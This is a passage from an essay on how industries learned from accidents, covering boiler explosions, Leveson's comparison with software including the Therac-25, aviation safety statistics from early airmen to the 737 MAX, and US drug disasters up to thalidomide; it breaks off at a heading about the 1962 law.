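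Parliament considered compulsory inspection but rejected it. Its committee reported in 1871 that such a law would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Nine of the committee's members represented Lancashire constituencies, and at least eleven came from manufacturing or merchant backgrounds. The more modest Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report every explosion, fatal or not, to the Board of Trade, which could hold an inquiry and published the results each year. The act did not require boilers to be inspected or the people in charge of them to be qualified. It covered the early steps of the learning loop, which were noticing each failure and looking for its cause.

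British boilers had already become safer by the time the Boiler Explosions Act passed in 1882. Explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to 36 in 1881, and stood at 38 in 1885. Deaths fell from 82 in 1870 to 33 in 1885. Bartrip offers several explanations without choosing between them. From 1865 boilermakers replaced wrought iron with mild steel, which is stronger, and in the 1870s they began to drill the rivet holes and rivet by machine. Private inspection spread, and an act of 1880 made it easier for workers to sue. Deaths may also have fallen because better medical care saved some of the injured.

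In the United States, reform on land came after another disaster. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The boiler failed at a lap joint, a lengthwise seam where one edge of the plate overlaps the other. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the joint flexes slightly whenever the pressure changes, and cracks can grow underneath it where inspectors cannot see them. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, and in 1914 it added a code for building them that states and cities could write into law. The 1914 code came 78 years after the Franklin Institute had recommended minimum standards to Congress.

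Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States in 1905, the year of the Brockton explosion. She credits the difference to the high standards Britain had enforced in the late nineteenth century. Both figures are consistent with earlier records. Hartford counted 259 American deaths in 1880, and British deaths were already down to 24 in 1884. But the totals exaggerate the difference in safety, because the United States had about twice as many people. Adjusting for population reduces the gap from 27-fold to about 14-fold. Leveson gives no count of boilers for either country, so her figures don't show the death rate per boiler.

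Her explanation also fits poorly with British law. On land, Parliament had required inquiries after explosions but left inspection to insurers and their customers. The low British death toll is therefore good evidence that a country could make its boilers much safer, but not that compulsory inspection was the only way to do it. American steamboats improved most when inspection became compulsory, while British factories improved when it was still voluntary. In both cases, people with money or authority at stake were examining boilers before they exploded.

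### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote about boilers as a warning to software engineers, who were starting to use computers to control dangerous machinery. In her view, methods for writing reliable software lagged behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind engines. Early safety valves and melting plugs had disappointed their inventors because nobody yet understood what went on inside a boiler. She thought software engineers were likewise adopting, and even mandating, techniques that no one had properly tested. She also saw people blaming operators of computer systems for accidents that the design had made likely, much as owners and operators had taken the blame for badly designed boilers.

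Her clearest example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer patients. Earlier machines of this type had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented an unsafe dose. The designers of the Therac-25 removed them and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer eventually added hardware safety devices.

She did not want to halt the use of computers. Watt's campaign against high-pressure steam had only delayed its use in Britain, and she preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current dangerous and so promoted safety devices for it. For software, she recommended simple designs that engineers could check. A Canadian company had built a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code. A British shutdown system, which regulators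 were then reviewing, had 100,000 lines and mixed its safety functions with ordinary control. She thought even the best methods could not check it.

Watt may have overstated the special danger of high pressure. According to Langlois and colleagues, explosions of low-pressure boilers injured more people in the United States before 1832 than explosions of high-pressure ones. Lessons transfer better between boilers than between programs. Wrought iron of the same quality and thickness behaves in much the same way in every boiler, so the Franklin Institute's strength tests applied even to boilers that nobody had built yet. Engineers can learn much less about one program by testing another. Leveson also saw a difference in the possible harm, because computers were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents might be disastrous.

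Steam equipment still kills people, though far less often. In April 2017 a pressure vessel in the steam system of a box factory in St. Louis burst at its base and flew through the roof. It killed a worker at the factory and three people in the neighbouring business where it landed. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the failure to corrosion, which was also the most common cause Marten could identify in 1866. The board found that an earlier repair had left some of the corroded metal in place.

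## Aviation: how the death rate fell as flying grew

Aviation accidents are more fully recorded than steam power accidents, but the record keepers changed their units several times, so only some of the figures can be compared. Before 1914 they counted dead airmen and guessed at the miles flown. The US Post Office counted its pilots. Airlines of the 1930s to 1950s reported passenger deaths per passenger-mile, and since the first jets the usual measure has been fatal accidents per million flights.

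### Airmen and mail pilots, 1908 to 1927

The Wright brothers had limited their risks by testing gliders first, but most of the pilots who followed them did not. The first person to die in a powered aeroplane was Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, Orville Wright's passenger in a crash in September 1908. The first pilot to die in flight was Eugène Lefebvre, near Paris a year later, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1909*. In January 1910 Léon Delagrange, one of the best-known pilots in Europe, died when the wings of his Blériot monoplane folded in a steep turn, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

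*Figures of Flight*, a newspaper cable from Paris, gives one observer's estimates for these years.

| Year | Miles flown | Deaths | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 27,500 | 3 | 9,200 |
| 1910 | 600,000 | 20 | 30,000 |
| 1911 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 29,600 |
| 1912 | about 12.5 million | 140 | 89,000 |

The mileages are rough because nobody logged every flight. The death counts are more reliable, but not exact. A 1911 article quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* put the number of deaths in America and Europe since 1908 at 102, of which 64 were in the first ten months of 1911. That leaves 38 before 1911, compared with 24 in the cable. On the cable's figures, cumulative deaths rose from 4 to 242 between the end of 1909 and the end of 1912, while cumulative miles rose from 28,500 to about 15.4 million. The power-law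 exponent between those points is 0.65, close to the 0.70 for western steamboats before 1852. Deaths per mile fell nearly tenfold in three years, while deaths per year rose from 3 to 140.

The US Air Mail Service began in May 1918 with army pilots, and civilians took over that August. Popular accounts disagree about how many pilots died, partly because some include mechanics. The Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* (1993) gives 43 pilots and mechanics. The US Postal Service (USPS) counts 34 pilots killed in crashes, or about one in six of the roughly 200 who flew the mail up to September 1927, although a 2016 USPS staff article gives 32. The risk per year of work was higher than that share suggests, because many pilots stayed only weeks or months, as USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department* shows.

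The air mail's death rate per mile fell quickly. Neatorama's *The Suicide Club* (2016), a popular web page and a weak source, puts it at one death for every 115,000 miles in 1919. In *The Memoirs of Will H. Hays* (1955), Hays recalls telling the Senate as Postmaster General, in about 1922, that the service had had one fatality in its last million miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* credits the Post Office with a whole year without a fatal accident in 1922. The pilot Walter Smith died after a crash that September, so this cannot have been the calendar year, but a run of twelve months is consistent with Hays's account. Instruments, ground beacons and lit emergency landing fields then made night flying routine.

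The mail pilots also made about 6,500 forced landings in the first five years. Even if all 43 deaths had occurred in those years, there would have been about 150 forced landings for each death. Their aircraft were light and slow enough to land in a field when the engine stopped, so pilots survived most engine failures and could report what had gone wrong.

### Airlines before the jets

Once airlines carried passengers, deaths were usually measured per passenger-mile. US government statistics for domestic airlines show more than 20 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930, and only about 1 in 1950. Life insurers kept their own figures to price policies for people who flew. The Society of Actuaries' *Aviation Statistics* gives 0.0011 passenger deaths per 1,000 passenger-hours for 1952 to 1964, and an estimated 0.0008 for 1961 to 1964 alone. At 327 miles an hour, the average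 speed of US airliners in 1965, the rate for the whole period is about 0.3 deaths per 100 million passenger-miles. The true figure was probably nearer 0.4, because the propeller aircraft of the 1950s were slower.

Airline captains had become much safer too. Their death rate on domestic routes in the same period was 0.0013 per 1,000 hours. The Society of Actuaries noted that regulations limited them to 1,000 hours a year. A captain's risk was therefore at most about 1 in 770 a year.

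Converting between passenger-miles and aircraft-miles requires knowing how full the aircraft were. However, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives fatal accidents per aircraft-mile from 1960. These figures can be compared with the early records because most early crashes killed only one or two people.

| Flying | Aircraft-miles per death or fatal accident |
|---|---|
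| All airmen, 1909 | 9,200 (deaths) |
| All airmen, 1912 | 89,000 (deaths) |
| US air mail, 1919 | 115,000 (deaths) |
| US air mail, about 1922 | 1 million (deaths) |
| US airlines, 1960 | 66 million (fatal accidents) |
| US airlines, 1990–2000 | 1.8 billion (fatal accidents) |

The improvement from top to bottom is about 190,000-fold. A traveller's risk on any one flight fell by less than that, because flights also became much longer.

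### Why the unit matters

*Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) compared nine measures of air safety then in use. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, objected to measuring exposure in miles or hours because a long flight is hardly more dangerous than a short one. Of 15 fatal accidents on US domestic jets between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude, and the flights that crashed were, if anything, slightly shorter than average. The average US airline flight grew from 534 miles in 1980 to 658 in 2000, which would lower the rate per mile by 19 percent even if flying became no safer.

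Barnett preferred the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight:

Q = (x1 + x2 + ... + xk) / N

N is the number of flights, and each x is the share of passengers who died in one of the k fatal accidents. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 whether the aircraft was full or half empty, and one that kills 4 people out of 48 counts as about 0.08. By this measure, a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight in a developed country fell from 1 in 1 million in the 1960s to 1 in 70 million in 2000–06. On flights within the developing world, it fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 million.

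He found that from 1987 to 2006, the risk of death for US airline passengers tended to be lower in years with more accidents of all kinds, though the correlation was weak (-0.18). Airlines with more nonfatal accidents also tended to have fewer deaths. So counting minor accidents is a poor way to measure danger, even though people can learn from them.

Barnett later used deaths per passenger boarding to measure the long trend. MIT News' *Study* reports the series he and Jan Reig Torra compiled, which includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

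| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 7 percent a year. The pace has stayed roughly the same for half a century, although Barnett had expected each further gain to be harder.

The newest figures depend heavily on whether they include the worst crash of 2025, Air India flight 171. The Boeing 787 came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, include it. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) leave it out until investigators have classified the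 cause.

| Count for 2025 | Fatal accidents | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | 8 | 38.7 | 0.21 |
| ICAO | 4 | 38 | 0.11 |
| Airbus | 3 | 35.2 | 0.09 |
| Boeing | 3 | 33.1 | 0.09 |

IATA's eight fatal accidents include four involving turboprops, which the two manufacturers don't count. ICAO covers only scheduled flights. IATA counts 394 deaths on board, while Boeing counts 67, plus 16 outside the aircraft. A single year is weak evidence of a trend. IATA's five-year average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

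### How many accidents it took

Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures of large Western-built jets since 1959. These accidents killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others. The totals exclude Soviet and Chinese aircraft, turboprops, sabotage and hijackings. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), which covers airliners of all types, gives averages of 11.8 fatal accidents and 173 deaths on board a year for 2020–24. Boeing's averages for 2016–25 are 3.1 and 112. If the ratios between these averages had held since 1959, airliners of all types would have had about 2,500 fatal accidents and nearly 50,000 deaths on board. This estimate is crude and probably low for deaths, because Soviet-built and propeller airliners once carried a larger share of passengers. It also excludes everyone who died on an airliner before 1959.

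The fatal accident rate for jets fell from more than 35 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than 5 in 1969, according to Boeing data cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Retired types, mostly early jets such as the 707, the DC-8 and the Comet, account for 7 percent of all jet departures but 41 percent of the fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft.

Boeing's figures also allow a test of the power-law model. Its regional rates imply about 285 million departures in 2016–25, with 31 fatal accidents. Departures had grown by 22 percent over the previous decade and the fatal accident rate had fallen by 60 percent, so 2006–15 must have had about 234 million departures and 64 fatal accidents. Cumulative fatal accidents therefore went from 550 to 614 as departures went from 479 million to 713 million:

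b = ln(614/550) / ln(713/479) = 0.28

If that exponent had held, there would have been about 60 fatal accidents in the next 285 million departures, twice the actual number. The exponent for 2016–25 alone is 0.15. The formula ties progress to doublings of exposure, which take longer once an industry is large. Airline safety still improved at about the same yearly pace, so the airlines must have been learning from more than their own crashes. Boeing's report makes a similar point when it describes safety work that examines flights that went well.

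The number of deaths a year barely reflects the growth in flying or the fall in the death rate. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021* shows about as many deaths a year in the 2010s as in the 1930s, when very few people flew.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service with the British airline BOAC in May 1952. It flew higher than propeller airliners, in smoother and thinner air, so its cabin needed more pressurization for people to breathe. An airliner's cabin is a cylinder under internal pressure, so the boiler formula pD/2t applies to it. With a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, a diameter of about ten feet and a skin around 0.03 inches thick, the average stress around the Comet's cabin was about 16,500 pounds per square inch. The cabin stretched and relaxed on every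 flight, whereas a boiler might hold its pressure for days.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, and a committee reviewed the possible causes. The committee thought fire the most likely cause, but engineers made dozens of changes to the aircraft to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, on charter to South African Airways, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate. Engineers had modified the fleet before anyone had found the cause of the first accident, and their changes did not address it.

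The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba with underwater cameras and brought up most of the aircraft. At the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, Arnold Hall's team fitted the pieces together on a frame to work out which part had failed first. An Italian pathologist had found ruptured lungs in the victims, which suggested that the cabin had burst.

Hall's team also took a Comet that had made 1,221 pressurised flights and put its cabin in a large water tank, with the wings sticking out at the sides. They repeatedly raised and released the pressure in the cabin while hydraulic jacks bent the wings as air would in flight. As in the steamboat inspectors' cold-water tests, a crack would not cause an explosion, so the cabin would stay in one piece for study. After the equivalent of another 1,836 flights, the cabin split from the corner of an opening in its side. The cause was metal fatigue,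 the slow growth of a crack under repeated loads. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples one about 900. A fishing boat later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof, which had a fatigue crack beside an aerial window.

Before the crashes, De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had survived many thousands of pressure cycles. But the company had earlier pumped up the same section to about twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal slightly at its most stressed points and left it compressed when the pressure came off, which slows the growth of cracks. The test section had therefore become more resistant to fatigue than any aircraft in service, so its test results did not apply to the fleet. The public inquiry, under Lord Cohen, accepted this explanation in 1955 and did not find anyone negligent.

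De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skin and stronger openings. The Comet 4 began flying the Atlantic in October 1958, a few weeks before the Boeing 707 did. Other manufacturers learned from the Comet's failures and began testing whole structures for fatigue and adding strips that would stop a crack before it ran the length of the cabin. Regulators adopted similar requirements.

Old aircraft still failed in unexpected ways. In 1988, part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. The plane had made 89,680 flights, and fatigue cracks had joined up along a lap joint, the same kind of seam that had failed in the Brockton shoe factory's boiler.

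### Cheaper ways to learn

The Comet investigators had to reconstruct the flights from wreckage because nothing on board had recorded them. David Warren, an Australian chemist who worked on the Comet problem, thought a recording of the crew's voices might have explained the crashes, and he built a prototype recorder that could survive a crash. Regulators began to require recorders in the late 1950s and 1960s. Recorders let investigators find a cause after fewer crashes, sometimes after only one.

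Investigation also became a separate profession. An agency that certifies aircraft might have to find fault with its own decisions if it also investigated accidents, so the United States gave that work to the National Transportation Safety Board, which neither writes nor enforces the rules. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, countries investigate accidents to prevent more of them and not to assign blame, as a Victorian coroner's jury sought to do. After the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, investigators found that ice had blocked the speed sensors and that the crew had then stalled the aircraft. Authorities recommended better sensors and better training for stalls at high altitude.

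Many countries still leave this job unfinished. IATA found that states had completed reports, as the treaty requires, on only 63 percent of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share ranged from 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States region, a group of former Soviet states, to 19 percent in Africa. ICAO, which audits national regulators, lists fixing known safety problems among their greatest weaknesses. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the third and weakest group of countries had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the leading group in 2018–22. Passengers in those countries fly in much the same aircraft. The gap comes mostly from failures in the later steps of the learning loop, although poorer airports and older fleets also contribute.

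Airlines can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misread when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for all US aviation. Pilots have less reason to keep quiet because NASA cannot punish them and removes their names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly.

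Simulators let crews practise engine failures without risking a real aircraft. Boeing's tables show the effect in flights for training, testing, demonstration and repositioning, which have had 42 fatal accidents since 1959, with 190 deaths on board, but none in 2016–25. Better aircraft also account for some of the improvement.

The content of crew training also changed. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel, although the other crew members knew the supply was low, and ten people died. Airlines began to teach captains to listen and junior officers to speak up. This training, called crew resource management, became standard practice in the 1980s, according to Airbus.

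### Do airlines learn from accidents?

Researchers have tried to measure this directly by asking whether an airline that has had more accidents later has fewer than otherwise expected. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied the accidents and incidents of US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have lower accident rates than those whose earlier troubles had similar causes. They explain that people tend to settle on a simple answer, such as blaming the pilot, when events are similar, but have to search more widely when causes vary. The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines. Generalists, which had a broader range of operations, improved more through the experience of others and general advances in technology.

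Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, used US data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. Airlines did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger, which people seem to have treated as proof that the system worked.

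Both studies are observational, and neither can fully separate learning from other changes after a crash, such as closer attention from regulators. An airline with an unusually bad year will also tend to have a better one next, by chance alone. But the finding about near misses deserves some weight, because it goes against what a hopeful reader would expect. Reporting systems can collect failures that did little harm, but people find those the easiest to ignore.

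### Whether a new design starts again

Experience with earlier airliners carries over to new designs, which have not repeated the accident record of 1959. Airbus sorts jets into four generations: early jets, those with better autopilots, those with electronic displays and navigation computers, and those with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. The last available ten-year averages for each generation are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. Airbus attributes much of the gain to particular inventions. Crashes in which a sound aircraft hits the ground under control were 87 percent less common in the third generation than in the second, because of better navigation displays and terrain warning systems. Accidents from loss of control were 91 percent less common in the fourth generation, with fly-by-wire,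 than in the third.

Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft make 79 percent of fourth-generation flights. Newer aircraft also tend to fly for richer airlines that use better airports. More seriously for this question, each curve begins only in the tenth year after a generation enters service, so it omits the early years, when a new design might do badly. The Airbus A320, the first of the fourth generation, had three fatal crashes in its first four years, at Habsheim in 1988, Bangalore in 1990 and near Strasbourg in 1992.

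Boeing's figures for each version of the 737 cover its whole life. They count crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone.

| Version | Such crashes | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

Two successive versions of the Boeing 737 each cut the fatal crash rate by about a factor of three, and the MAX then raised it by about the same factor. The MAX's two crashes and its crash rate imply about 7.4 million departures. At its predecessor's rate, the expected number of fatal crashes over that many departures would be 0.6, and the chance of two or more would be about one in eight. Chance is still a poor explanation, because both crashes happened within two years of the aircraft's entry into service and had the same cause.

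So a new design does lose some of the earlier gains in safety, but far from all of them. Even the MAX's rate is less than a hundredth of the rate for jets in 1959. Most of what makes a flight safe is the training, air traffic control, maintenance and rules already in place when a new design enters service.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The company wanted the MAX to handle like its predecessor so that pilots could switch between them without expensive simulator training. MCAS used a single sensor on the side of the nose, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing gave the software much more power over the tail, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

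Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so the MCAS software repeatedly pushed it down until the crew lost control. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft the night before. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, helped that crew switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. Their report did not fully describe the problem, so the next crew took off without knowing its extent.

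Within days, investigators and Boeing understood roughly what had happened. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway tail motor and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The agency's analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in the same way and killed 157 people. Its crew had switched off the tail motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

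Unlike the Comet, which had gone back into service with fixes for the wrong fault, the MAX stayed in service after its fault was known but before a fix was installed. The inquiry by the House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020) traced the error further back, to the aircraft's certification. The FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing's employees, and its own engineers did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds, but nobody had tested that assumption on crews facing the many alarms that a failed sensor set off at once.

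China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The new software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must now train for it in a simulator, an expense that Boeing had designed MCAS to avoid.

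## Medicines: disasters that led to testing before sale

Experience with earlier drugs does much less to make a new drug safe than experience with earlier aircraft does for a new aircraft, because a new drug can harm the body in a way that no earlier drug did. Medicines therefore have no single failure curve like that of the steamboats or the airlines. Each drug has its own, so a total count of all the doses people have ever taken would mean very little. The procedure for finding a drug's harms while few people are taking it is what matured. In the United States, three disasters did much to shape that procedure.

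Before 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without any evidence that it was safe. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that the federal law of 1906 dealt only with strength, purity and labelling, and left the government to prove that a label was false. When the government prosecuted the seller of Banbar, a weed extract for diabetes, it showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the product. The jury still decided for the seller, because the government also had to prove that he knew the product was worthless.

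### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, worked well as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet industrial solvent. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Massengill sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

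The elixir killed 105 people according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995), or 107 according to Meadows. Many of the dead were children with sore throats. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) says more than 300 people went to hospital, so about a third of the known victims died.

Doctors in Tulsa noticed that patients were dying after taking an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product, and the American Medical Association received their reports on 11 October. Its laboratory had identified the solvent by the next day, according to EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal*, and animal experiments at the University of Chicago then confirmed that the solvent was the poison. This took about five weeks from the first shipments, which was quick because the victims had all taken the same medicine and fell ill soon afterwards.

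Getting the bottles back was harder. In its first telegrams, Massengill asked for the product's return without mentioning that it was lethal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They checked thousands of sales slips and questioned 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities had jailed him. A South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and none had died. The inspector heard from locals that a man had died, found a bottle of the elixir on his grave, and learned that four of the doctor's patients had died.

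The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons. Less than six gallons, or 2.4 percent of the supply, had caused all the deaths. At the same rate, the full supply would have killed about 4,300 people.

The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could charge Massengill with misbranding. If the label had read "solution", the company would have broken no law. A bill to replace the 1906 act had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. From 1938, a manufacturer had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA did not object within a set time, the drug was approved automatically.

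### The Cutter polio vaccine

The polio vaccine of 1955 had undergone far more testing, including a 1954 field trial that immunised about half a million children. Its makers grew poliovirus and killed it with formaldehyde, so that it could no longer cause disease but still prompted the body to make antibodies. When the trial's success became public on 12 April 1955, the government licensed six manufacturers, and vaccination began within days.

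On 25 April the US Public Health Service heard of a child in Chicago who had become paralysed about a week after receiving vaccine from Cutter Laboratories. By the next evening it knew of six cases, and on 27 April it asked Cutter to recall all its vaccine. Investigators had to show that the vaccine was to blame, since some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) used data from the previous five years to estimate how many cases to expect. Among 309,000 children who had received Cutter vaccine in school clinics, 5 cases were expected and 35 occurred. For three other manufacturers, the numbers were close to those expected. In 43 of the 55 Cutter cases with complete records, paralysis had begun in the limb that received the injection, as it usually did in monkeys injected with live virus.

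About 409,000 people had received the vaccine. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases, 158 of them paralytic and 11 fatal. Only 79 of these patients had been vaccinated. The others were relatives or neighbours, most of whom had presumably caught the virus from vaccinated children. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* gives a later federal count of 260 cases. Much larger figures, such as the 40,000 cases that Fitzpatrick (2006) reports in *The Cutter Incident*, include mild infections.

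The risk varied greatly between batches. Two batches accounted for 44,000 of the school inoculations and 67 of the 98 cases linked to those clinics. Their rate was 152 cases per 100,000 inoculations, compared with 12 for the other batches.

Treanor (2006) notes in *The Cutter Incident* that formaldehyde did not always kill all of the virus, and that the manufacturers did not fully understand the process. Their own tests fairly often found live virus after the treatment should have been complete. But they had to send the government records only for the batches they wanted to sell, so regulators did not hear about the near misses, which were the batches the manufacturers had thrown away.

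That left the final safety tests, which could examine only a sample of each batch. A small sample can prove little. Under the 3/n rule, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n. Suppose a laboratory tests the equivalent of 500 doses and finds no live virus. Even if the test never misses live virus, the result supports only the claim that fewer than 6 doses in 1,000 contain it. Among 400,000 children, that could still mean nearly 2,400 doses with live virus.

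The government suspended all polio vaccination on 7 May, after more than four million inoculations, and began releasing batches under stricter standards on 13 May. It made the testing rules compulsory, placed more inspectors in the factories and set up a permanent surveillance unit, which tabulated cases by batch so that it could link cases in different states to the same batch. By the autumn the unit had found no evidence against any batch released under the new standards.

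### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. Routine tests on rodents had found it non-toxic, according to *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, and doctors began recommending it for morning sickness. West Germans took a million doses a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The drug was on sale in 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* concludes that nobody will ever know how many pregnant women took it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children, many of whom had shortened or missing limbs.

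Doctors took years to find the cause. The drug did its damage during about two weeks early in pregnancy, but nobody could see the effect until the child was born months later. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, people suspected a genetic condition, pollution or nuclear radiation. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of affected children and to their doctors. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, and that the share rose to half when he asked about the drug by name. Lenz told Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and a medical meeting five days later, and the company withdrew the drug that month. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently noticed the same link.

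The deformities that thalidomide caused had previously been so rare that even a few cases in one hospital stood out. If the drug had instead doubled the rate of a common birth defect, doctors might have taken many more years to notice.

| Product | Time from first sale to finding the cause | People exposed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | About 5 weeks | More than 300 in hospital | About 105 deaths |
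| Cutter vaccine | About 2 weeks | About 409,000 vaccinated | 158 paralytic cases, 11 deaths |
| Thalidomide | About 4 years | Unknown, in 46 countries | More than 10,000 children |

Of the three, the elixir was by far the most likely to kill someone who took it, but thalidomide harmed far more people. The total harm depended heavily on how long each product stayed on sale before anyone recognised the problem.

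### How the United States largely escaped

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. FDA supervisors gave the application to Frances Kelsey, their newest reviewer, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). It was her second application. Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days.

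Kelsey's colleagues found that the English translations of the German studies did not match the originals, and saw hints that the body might not absorb the drug as Merrell described. University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* recounts that many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than science. Kelsey sent the application back as inadequate. While waiting for better evidence, she learned that some patients in Europe had developed nerve damage, and she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She refused Merrell's repeated requests for approval until Lenz's findings ended the dispute.

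Kelsey first refused thalidomide because the evidence was poor, before she knew that it caused birth defects. The delay gave time for the harm to emerge in other countries, so the United States learned about it mostly from injuries to children elsewhere. Taussig, an American heart specialist who went to Europe to investigate, was convinced that the US system would ordinarily have approved the drug.

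The United States did not avoid thalidomide entirely. While its application to sell the drug was pending, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors as research, and the doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants.

### Why the 1962 law was mostly about effectiveness

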